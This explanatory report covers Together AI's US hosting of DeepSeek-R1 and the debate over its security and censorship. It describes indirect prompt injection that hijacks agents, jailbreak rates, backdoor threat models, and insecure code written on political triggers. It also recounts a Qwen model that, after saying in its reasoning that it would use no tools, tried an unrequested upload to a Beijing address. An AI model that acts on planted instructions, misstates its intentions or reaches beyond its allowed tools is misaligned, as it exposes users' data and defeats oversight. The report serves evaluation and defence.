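# Together AI's US hosting of DeepSeek-R1 and the debate over Chinese open models

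## What Together AI offered in early 2025

Together AI is a San Francisco cloud company that rents out computing power and sells access to AI models built by other organizations. It was founded in 2022 and its chief executive is Vipul Ved Prakash, according to *Together AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, released the chat model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 has the same architecture as V3 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*.

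DeepSeek's chat app came out on 10 January and quickly rose to the top of Apple's US App Store, Stoyanovich (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*. Everything Americans typed into it went to a Chinese company. By 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, Together AI (2025) was selling access to the same model on its own machines and assuring customers that their data would not go back to DeepSeek. It made a similar offer for V3, but the sales page, *Interested in running DeepSeek-V3 in production?*, is undated, so it is less clear when the V3 service began.

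Together could do this because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Together also needed permission to sell access to R1. DeepSeek gave that permission by releasing it under the MIT license, a short and permissive software license. Together AI's undated sales page, *DeepSeek*, tells customers that they may adapt the models, use them commercially and deploy them anywhere. A company that runs a model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it is called a host, or inference provider. No host could have done the same with o1, whose weights OpenAI has not published.

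### The path of a request

If a lawyer asks R1 to summarize a contract through DeepSeek's own app, website or programming interface, the text goes to servers that Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. controls. Those servers run the model and send back the summary. In its privacy policy of 14 February 2025, DeepSeek (2025) states that it stores the information it collects in China, keeps a user's inputs for as long as the account exists, and may share them with law enforcement and public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) reported that the company also uses inputs to train its models. European users deal directly with the Chinese company, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question* from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, so Chinese law applies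 to their text as soon as it arrives, even if their home law applies too.

(There is a small disagreement about when DeepSeek disclosed this. The IAPP describes the policy of December 2024 as silent on where the data went, while BGR was already quoting the sentence about servers in China in January. Either way the disclosure came before or just after Together's offer.)

If the lawyer instead uses another company's app that relies on DeepSeek's API, that company receives the text too. DeepSeek's policy does not cover the app's users, and DeepSeek leaves it to the developer to tell them what happens to their data.

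When the lawyer switches to Together, the software sends the same contract to Together's address, with a key that identifies the account. Together's machines, which already hold a copy of R1's weights, split the text into tokens, compute the summary and return it. DeepSeek has no part in these steps, because the weights are numbers that the host's software multiplies, and they open no connection to the company that made them. Together AI states in its documentation that hosted models "do not call out to the model author."

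Together AI, a company under American law, can still keep the lawyer's contract. In its December 2025 privacy policy, it reserves the right to disclose personal data in response to valid requests from a court or government agency, and promises to notify the customer of law enforcement requests unless the law forbids it. For most American businesses, this change of custodian is a large improvement, but someone outside the firm can still read the contract.

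### Why most users needed a host

The lawyer could in principle avoid both companies by running R1 in the office, but few people could do this in practice. R1 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, which fill about 671 GB of memory at one byte each. A high-end gaming card of early 2025 had 24 or 32 GB. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, put the requirement at 800 GB or more in *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*. A running model needs working space on top of its weights. AWS recommended a machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Eight of the older H100 chips, at 80 GB each, have only 640 GB, which is too little even for the weights.

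R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters, about 5.5% of the total, for any one token. This reduces the computation required but not the memory. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*, by Nvidia employee Pounds, each layer contains 256 "experts," or blocks of weights, and passes each token to eight of them. The next token may need a different eight, so all 256 must stay in memory.

The same design makes it economical for customers to share a server. Pounds gives a top speed of 3,872 tokens a second for one eight-chip server, presumably summed over many simultaneous requests, and no single office sends enough questions to keep it busy. Together later rented out a server with eight H200s for $0.67 a minute, or about $965 a day. At Together's January price per token, that would buy about 138 million tokens. A customer who needs fewer than that in a day spends less by paying per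 token, and the host can use the rest of the server's capacity for other customers.

### The offer and its price

Together's announcement of 31 January had four parts:

- The full R1, at $7 per million tokens.
- Three R1 distilled models. These are smaller models, one from Meta's Llama family with 70 billion parameters and two from Alibaba's Qwen family with 14 billion and 1.5 billion, which DeepSeek had trained further on 800,000 examples that R1 wrote.
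- A free version of the Llama model, slower and with tighter limits on use.
- "Opt-out privacy controls."

The distilled models are not R1, and Together took care to point this out because several competitors sold only the small ones. The two were often confused. For example, *AI chipmaker Cerebras says it's been 'crushed with demand' for China's DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), in Fortune, reported that Cerebras had begun offering a "70-billion-parameter version" of R1 that same week. However, 70 billion parameters is the size of the Llama model, not of R1.

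Together advertised its R1 price as nine times cheaper than o1, but it was expensive compared with DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, according to PromptHub's *DeepSeek Reasoner (R1) overview*. DeepSeek's discount on V3 at the time did not apply to R1, and R1's reasoning steps counted as output at the full rate, according to a copy of DeepSeek's price page in Apidog's *DeepSeek API* (2025).

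A firm with 1,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each would send R1 10 million input tokens. If R1 wrote 2,000 tokens about each contract, including its reasoning, the output would be 2 million tokens. Together quoted a single rate in January, which the table applies to both input and output.

| Service | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service, January 2025 | $0.55 / $2.19 | $9.88 |
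| Together, 31 January 2025 | $7 / $7 | $84.00 |
| Together, later standard rate | $3 / $7 | $44.00 |
| Together, later "Throughput" version | $0.55 / $2.19 | $9.88 |

The firm would have paid about eight and a half times as much to keep its contracts away from DeepSeek. That multiple falls toward 3 when nearly all the tokens are output and rises toward 13 when nearly all are input. The gap did not last, because Together's later Throughput version of R1's May 2025 update cost exactly what DeepSeek had charged for the original. Large customers had a cheaper option sooner. On 12 February, Together began leasing clusters of 128 to 2,048 H200s for three to twelve months. Together AI's *Deploy DeepSeek-R1 at scale* (2025) estimated that R1 would cost these customers $1.30 to $1.90 per million tokens, assuming long inputs and short answers.

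The price gap was narrower for V3. DeepSeek's introductory prices ended on 8 February, after which it charged $0.27 for input and $1.09 for output, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V3 ends promotional pricing updates API service rates* (2025). At those rates, the 1,000 contracts would cost $4.88 at DeepSeek, compared with $15 at the $1.25 flat rate that Together later listed.

### What the promise covered

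Together's central claim was that customer data "is never shared back with DeepSeek." That follows from how hosting works, and nothing in the company's later documents contradicts it. But early customers had to trust Together's handling of their data in general, because the company did not announce an independent audit of its security controls, the SOC 2 Type II, until July 2025.

Together's claims about location were less precise. In January it wrote of "our own data centers" without naming a country. In February it wrote of "North American data centers," which would include Canada and Mexico. The sign-up page for its clusters, Together AI's *Interested in running DeepSeek-R1 in production?*, lists servers as "available in North America," a weaker claim because requests could still go to servers elsewhere. The undated sales page has the heading "US-Based Infrastructure" above a line about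 "secure North American servers," though the two are not equivalent. Together also had data centers in the European Union by October 2025, according to Together AI's *EU Data Centers and Dedicated Model Deployment* (2025). Together AI's *DeepSeek-V3-0324*, a page for the March 2025 update of V3, advertises that model as "Served in the EU."

Together may well have run every R1 request in early 2025 in the United States, but it had not committed to doing so, or to keeping text in the country. The clearest sign came in October 2026, when it started selling US processing as a separate product. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the price at 25% above the standard rate, which raises DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a current DeepSeek model, from $0.30 to $0.375 per million input tokens. That guarantee covers only where the model runs, and Together's documentation expressly excludes where data "is stored,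 logged, or routed." According to an older copy of the same documentation, Together AI's *Privacy and security*, ordinary pay-per-token customers could not choose a region.

Together did not make a third promise, "never stored," in January 2025 either. An opt-out implies a default that applies unless the customer objects. According to its older documentation, Together stored prompts and answers by default and might use them to improve its products, but trained models on them only if the customer agreed. That copy is undated, so it is good but not conclusive evidence of the default in early 2025. It also conflicts with another version of the sales page, Together AI's *DeepSeek*, which advertises "no data retention by default." That version of the sales page most likely came after a change of policy, but it could have been wrong.

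Together has since improved its default, and new organizations now start with zero data retention, meaning that Together does not save the text of requests and answers after serving them. The documentation describes this default only for new organizations, so administrators of older accounts would do well to check the setting. Even with it on, Together keeps token counts, model names and timestamps for billing, along with account details and any files the customer uploads, according to Together AI's *Zero data retention*. For some "passthrough" models in its catalog, Together forwards the text to another provider. DeepSeek's models are not among them, and zero retention turns passthrough off.

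### Other hosts, and what came after R1

Several other companies also offered R1. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, added it to its product and made a stricter promise than Together about where data is processed. Gomez wrote in *About the R1 model used for Pro Search on Perplexity* that all processing for its users happens within US territory. Nvidia put the full model on its developer site. Amazon let customers set up R1 on rented machines from late January and later added a pay-per-token version. By then, according to Amazon, thousands of customers had deployed R1 models on its Bedrock service. The chipmaker Groq offered R1 too. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told Fortune that if you use DeepSeek's app, you "are sending your data to China," and that people should use an American host instead.

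In December 2025 Together began redirecting requests for R1 to the May 2025 update, and a few days later it withdrew the distilled Llama model from pay-per-token service. The business of hosting Chinese models has still grown. As of late 2026, Together serves GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and it has announced Tencent's Hy4. All seven models on the launch list for its US-only service came from Chinese developers. Fireworks AI, another American host, also sells US-only processing, and the model listed in its *US-only Serverless* is Kimi K3.

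Hardly anyone disputes that Together AI's hosting keeps users' text away from DeepSeek. People disagree about whether running a Chinese model on American machines makes it secure, since its weights may carry weaknesses or even a backdoor, a harmful behavior that someone deliberately trained in. They also disagree about whether the model still censors its answers when DeepSeek isn't running it, and whether American companies that host Chinese models help the United States or China in the competition between them.

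## Does US hosting make a Chinese model secure?

Hosts argue that DeepSeek sees none of the traffic because the weights are only numbers on the hosts' own machines. DeepSeek also cannot alter the copy of R1 on Together's machines, whereas a company that runs its own service can replace the model overnight or give one customer a different version, and outsiders would struggle to notice. If R1 has a flaw, every customer gets the same flaw, and researchers can download the same file and look for it.

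Critics accept much of this. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which investigated Chinese models in 2026, agree that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk to data, but they worry about how the models behave. In their joint report, they argue that a business that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. If R1 tends to write careless code, hosting it in the United States will not change that.

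Both sides are right about different risks:

| Risk | What a US host changes | Who can reduce the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer receives users' text | Removes nearly all of this risk | The host, through its rules on storage and access |
| The model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document | Nothing, unless the host adds filters | The customer, by choosing a more resistant model and limiting what it may do |
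| The model writes insecure code | Nothing | The customer, by reviewing the code |
| The weights contain a backdoor | Keeps the developer from adding one later, but leaves any that is already there | Nobody can do so reliably |
| The model does harm with tools | Little, because the tools often run on the customer's machines | The customer, by blocking outgoing connections |

The claim that a model is only numbers has one exception. When a developer invents a new architecture, the download may include program files that tell the host's software how to use the weights. These files are ordinary code, so they could open a network connection or read a disk. A popular software library from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, runs them only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code." A careful host reads the files first or writes its own replacement, but customers generally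 have to trust that it did.

### Malicious instructions

An agent is a model that software allows to take actions on a user's behalf. Suppose a law firm uses R1 as an agent to read incoming contracts and send email. The other side hides an instruction in a contract to forward the client's file to an outside address. If the model follows it, the attacker has hijacked the agent. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls this indirect prompt injection. The server's location doesn't affect whether the model follows the hidden instruction.

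In September 2025, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the best-known test of DeepSeek's models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, R1's May 2025 update and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on the May update, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

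CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the May update answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. This result matters more to a business that runs a public chatbot on R1 than to the law firm, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally. CAISI's results therefore apply to the model a US host would offer before adding any protections.

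CAISI's headline figures are averages for US models, so they don't show how R1 compares with gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that a host could have downloaded in the same way. An article on CryptoRank complained that CAISI had also left out DeepSeek's newest versions and ignored the fact that users can run the models themselves, but these are weaker objections because they bear more on CAISI's findings about price and performance than on security. The release was also openly political, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick using it to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." None of these objections would plausibly erase a twelvefold gap, however.

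The evidence was more mixed by 2026. CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not report on hijacking, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did. CAISI planted attacks in simulated email, calendars and documents given to the model. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI's cautious wording ("probably more robust") is appropriate, because this part of the test covered only one type of attack with one goal.

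The security company F5 got a different result in July 2026. On its index of resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81.13 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. The two tests used different attacks, so both results could be right. Either way, Chinese models vary so much that the developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well a model resists such attacks.

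Hosts can also add protection. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters and the Chinese models without any, as if a customer were running the weights alone. It warned that a hosted version might score differently. A host that screens incoming documents for planted instructions might narrow the gap, but customers would need to see tests of that host's service to know.

### Insecure code

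The most widely discussed evidence about R1's code comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike sells security products, and its article ends with an offer of a free trial. The company tested whether R1 writes worse code when the prompt mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in China but unrelated to the task.

The researchers gave each model 50 coding tasks and told it whom it was working for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan." They ran each task five times with each of 121 such descriptions, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model graded the code. On 85 responses that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

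R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. In one example, R1 wrote sound payment code for an unnamed customer, but for a financial institution in Tibet it wrote secret values directly into the program. The Tibet code was also invalid, yet the response included an assurance that it followed "PayPal's best practices."

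The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the responses are independent, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly 3% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline. It does not say whether it corrected for making so many comparisons. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any one number, because CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for descriptions that mention Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), which are the subjects one would have guessed in advance.

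CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so its result would apply to R1 on Together's servers too. It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation was that training R1 to follow the party line had taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association also affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

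Others have since looked for the same effect in newer models. In May 2026 Booz Allen (2026), a large US defense contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6, with prompts worded much like CrowdStrike's. SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder the increase was about 130%.

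Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reported a smaller gap in Qwen3-Coder, whose apps were 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defense contractor than when it was a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's CCP alignment, and the gap went away. If that holds up, an American host could help by serving a repaired copy, which a host in any country could also do. But Hirundo publishes such copies, and anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no outside replication by 1 November.

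*SecDrift* (2026), an academic test, found no significant overall change in code security when the prompt named an industry. This is compatible with CrowdStrike's result, because naming an industry is much less provocative than naming Tibet. Measured vulnerability rates also depend heavily on the method. In *SecDrift*, R1 wrote code for only 43% of the prompts, and only 1.8% of that code was vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test.

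The effect is probably real in some models, but its size is unknown, and the organizations that reported it all sell something related to it. The baseline may matter more to customers. If CrowdStrike's grading is roughly right, about one in five of R1's programs was vulnerable even without a political trigger. A firm that doesn't review its AI-written code is therefore at risk whatever affiliation it mentions in its prompts.

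### Tools and backdoors

A model with tools can still output a text command to connect to an outside server, which the software around it then runs.

In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own models, reported a case of this. It had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Just beforehand, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet access.

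This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model did the task properly when Cohere reran the prompt. But rare events add up on a busy service. With 10 million agent turns every week, there might be as many as 100 of these calls, Cohere estimated in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026).

Cohere could not tell whether anyone had intended the upload. Researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought it was more likely a leftover from training. The details fit that explanation, since the string was a placeholder with nothing secret in it, and a model trained on tasks in Alibaba's own cloud might well have learned to upload there. Either way, the customer has much the same problem. If the agent's tools ran on a developer's laptop, hosting the model in the US would not have stopped the upload, but a rule that blocks unknown outgoing connections would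 have.

A backdoor is behavior that a developer deliberately builds into a model to appear only on a particular trigger. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen, Hirundo and Cohere all found behavior that looks suspicious, but none of their findings shows that a developer deliberately put a backdoor in a released Chinese model.

Ordinary testing also cannot dispel this suspicion. The House committees warn that the behavior of Chinese models can differ in ways that standard evaluations may not detect, and a simple calculation supports the warning. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The model would pass every test that didn't include that sequence, and a tester who tried a million sequences every second would need about three million years to get through all 10²⁰ of them.

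A large test can miss rare behavior even if the behavior needs no secret trigger. If it occurs on average once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 30,250 prompts, the size of CrowdStrike's, has about a 26% chance of producing it at least once. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 prompts.

A developer also has reasons not to plant a backdoor. It could never recall the weights, so anyone who found the backdoor, even years later, would have proof, and the company's foreign business would probably not survive. The attacker would also need a way to get the trigger into the model's input, such as a web page that an agent reads, and a way to profit from what the model did. Stealing data through the developer's own app would be far easier. A backdoor in R1 is therefore unlikely, but these arguments are less reassuring to a defense ministry, which has to consider an attacker willing to sacrifice a company's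 reputation for one good opportunity.

### Attackers with their own copies

Much of the alarm about Chinese models in 2026 concerned a different danger, that criminals or hostile states would download the weights and use them to attack others, whether or not the victims were any provider's customers.

The hacking risk from open-weight models grew quickly during the year. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that these models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. That month, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The model completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread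 of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that the same abilities help defenders.

Refusals matter less once an attacker has the weights, because anyone who can modify a model can train it to stop refusing. The House committees put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. They also point to break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

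A ban on American hosting would do very little about this danger. An attacker who already has the weights can run the model on private machines or rent some in another country. The ban might inconvenience unskilled attackers who depend on cheap hosted access, but a host can filter their requests and close their accounts, which nobody can do with a private copy. Limiting the danger would require restricting the release of the weights or strengthening the defenses of likely targets.

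### What would settle the question

The dispute over code would be the easiest to resolve. A university or government laboratory with no commercial stake could name its trigger words in advance and test them on several Chinese and American open-weight models. It could then attack the resulting programs to test whether they are vulnerable, rather than relying on another model's judgment. It should include subjects that are sensitive in Washington, since American models may also have spillovers. CAISI could also repeat its hijacking tests on Together's service and publish the results beside those for the bare weights.

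Backdoors are harder to rule out, because finding none means little until someone knows how often the search would succeed. Researchers could measure this by planting backdoors in some copies of an open model and giving all the copies to a team that doesn't know which ones are altered. If the team finds nearly all of the planted backdoors and then finds none in R1, that would be real evidence in R1's favor. If outsiders could reproduce a trigger for harmful behavior in R1, that would prove the behavior exists, but proving that DeepSeek intended it would probably take the company's training records or a witness.

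## Does censorship remain when the model runs in the West?

Censorship is much easier to test for than a backdoor because the likely triggers are well known. For example, anyone can ask a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. But people who tried this in early 2025 came to opposite conclusions. Some thought DeepSeek's own service did the censoring, so a Western host's customers would avoid it. Others thought DeepSeek had trained the censorship into the weights, so Together's customers would still get it.

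Soon after V3's release, Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, argued in *Was Zuck Right About Chinese AI Models* that the censorship happens "in the cloud layer." He asked DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models whether anything politically significant happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi Jinping is a good president. On Xu's laptop, both models answered both questions. On the companies' own sites, DeepSeek's model declined both, while Alibaba's Qwen answered the first and returned an error on the second. Xu advised Western companies to run the weights themselves or use another host.

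But Xu also tried such a host, Nebius, with data centers in Finland and France, and the result doesn't fit that conclusion well. Qwen answered both questions there. DeepSeek's model refused the one about 1989 and answered the one about Xi in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency. Xu may have been comparing different models, since the laptop ran the older DeepSeek-V2 and Xu doesn't say which version Nebius served. The test had only two questions and took less than an hour, and Xu called for more rigorous work.

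### Filters and training

A service filter is separate software that blocks or deletes a model's answers. DeepSeek's filter was easy to notice because the app sometimes displayed an answer and then replaced it with an apology.

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They asked each question five times in English and in each of two forms of written Chinese, and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers. DeepSeek's service, then running V3, blocked 88 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once. It blocked some before the model had written anything, including the Tiananmen question in Chinese. In 62% of DeepSeek's blocks, the model had already begun to answer. For example, when asked who leads China,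 the model would mention Xi Jinping and the filter would usually cut it off.

The deleted answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones and had already reached the user's computer. So the model itself did not block them, and a customer running the same weights without the filter would have kept them.

Trained-in censorship is part of the model's weights. The developer trains the model on examples of refusals or answers that follow the official line, or rewards it for producing them, until it gives them by itself. The model never writes the forbidden answer, so no filter has to delete it.

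Chinese rules give developers a reason to use both training and filters. AI services must "uphold the core socialist values" and must not generate content that the law forbids. Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone cannot guarantee this. A model's output is partly random, it sometimes invents things even in response to harmless questions, and users can often talk it out of a refusal. A filter catches some of what training misses, but it has weaknesses too. Of the 349 questions that the five services blocked partway through an answer, only 29 were blocked that way in all five attempts. A developer that could be shut down for a bad answer would presumably want a model that seldom writes one. According to Taiwan News, the House Select Committee on the CCP also described both levels of censorship in a report on DeepSeek.

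### What R1 censors

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on R1. It first tested an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of those prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, so isolating censorship specific to R1 required questions that other models would not refuse.

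They took their topics from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and sorted them into 96 categories. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics, and the researchers found many more in Reddit and Twitter posts. They discarded any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe. They asked R1 the rest and kept only those it censored, which left 10,030.

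R1 refused outright in 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and predicted "complete reunification."

The researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, so the 10,030 prompts do not show how often it censors questions about China. The paper gives no starting count for the Reddit and Twitter questions, but it allows a rough estimate for the GPT-4o questions. About 1,033 of the original 1,164 remain, making up 10.3% of the final set, so R1 censored at least 89% of them.

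A second test avoids most of this problem. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, and the researchers counted all 2,880 results. R1 censored every question on 66 topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of 1958 to 1962. The topics still came from deleted articles, so the result applies to subjects Chinese censors care about.

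It matters how the researchers accessed R1, because DeepSeek's own service could have added a filter. Naseh and colleagues write that all their experiments used released open-weight models, but they don't name a host or hardware for R1. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a roundup of research, describes the weights as "locally run." The answers also look like a product of training, since R1 wrote fluent paragraphs of official language where a filter would typically leave an error message or a blank.

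### What a host's customer would have met

The researchers gave the same 10,030 prompts to V3, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and to the R1 distilled models, which they ran on their own chips. The results give a good idea of what different customers of a Western host would have seen.

| Model | Prompts censored, out of 10,030 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | All, because of how the researchers chose them | 100% |
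| V3, through Azure | 1,344 | 13.4% |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | About 29 | 0.29% |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 1.5B | About 26 | 0.26% |
| R1 distilled, Llama 70B | About 15 | 0.15% |

Together's first R1 offer included all three of these distilled models. The answers a customer got depended far more on the model they chose than on the country where it ran. A customer who asked about Taiwan's independence movement could have got a stock official answer from R1 and a substantive one from the distilled Llama model, from the same host under the same privacy promise.

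Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same period, refused only 13 of the prompts when the researchers ran the weights, but Alibaba's own website censored the same model much more heavily. Nearly all of QwQ's censorship therefore came from the website, whereas most of R1's was in the weights.

Models trained on R1's answers didn't pick up R1's censorship, probably because the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used contained very few censored answers. To test how many it would take, Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the censorship spread to some other political topics. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so a customer who checked only those would probably have missed the censorship.

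A test from July 2026 fits this explanation. CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells customized models, trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. A DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the model trained from it said the evidence showed they existed. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts, and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. Companies that train on a Chinese model's outputs should still check what those outputs say about China, since 30 bad examples can be enough to affect the new model.

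### Answers that leave things out

Counting refusals and stock answers misses cases where a model responds at length but omits the important part. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) looked for such omissions by comparing R1's reasoning with its final answers. R1 was asked, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. In 72 cases, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. Another 12 requests returned an error or a blank. None of this happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. The paper also found that R1's answers tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilization.

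These figures add up to only 13% of topics, far below the rates in *R1dacted*, even though both teams drew on the same archive of deleted articles. The studies' different definitions explain at least part of the gap. A slogan about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan," so it would pass Qiu and colleagues' test but fail the one in *R1dacted*. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own programming interface. The errors and blanks probably came from a filter there, and the study cannot prove that the omissions came from the model's weights.

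CAISI avoided that uncertainty by running the weights itself. In its September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models, according to NIST. Ticong reports that on one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

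CAISI used a larger set of questions that December, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. For each question, it listed government talking points and measured the share a model agreed with. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English, and CAISI found it minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. An American customer who writes in English would therefore see much less of Kimi's censorship than one who writes in Chinese.

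R1's May 2025 update scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Together's switch to the update that same month and the loss of the distilled Llama model left its customers with worse options as far as censorship is concerned.

In one comparison, Kimi produced more propaganda outside its developer's service. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with Swedish government funding, compared K2 Thinking on the American platform Hugging Face with the version on Kimi's international website. The Hugging Face version stayed close to the official line on Xinjiang and Taiwan's democracy. The website gave more balanced answers to some questions, citing Human Rights Watch among others, although a filter cut off several answers partway through. The researchers think web search, which only the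 website had, probably explains the difference. If so, a Western host could improve the model's answers by adding search, and could do better than Kimi's own site by also leaving out the filter.

There is less evidence on the newest models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will write material for influence campaigns. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier version of the model Together now sells, complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. For V4 Pro, the drop was 55 percentage points. The drop was less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the benign ones. The benchmark also considers censorship by the provider, so these drops may not come entirely from the weights. Still, they suggest that censorship continued after R1.

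### Retraining

A host can try to train the censorship out. Perplexity tried this in 2025 with a version of R1 that it named R1 1776, after the year of American independence. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on this material. It then published the new weights so other hosts could use them.

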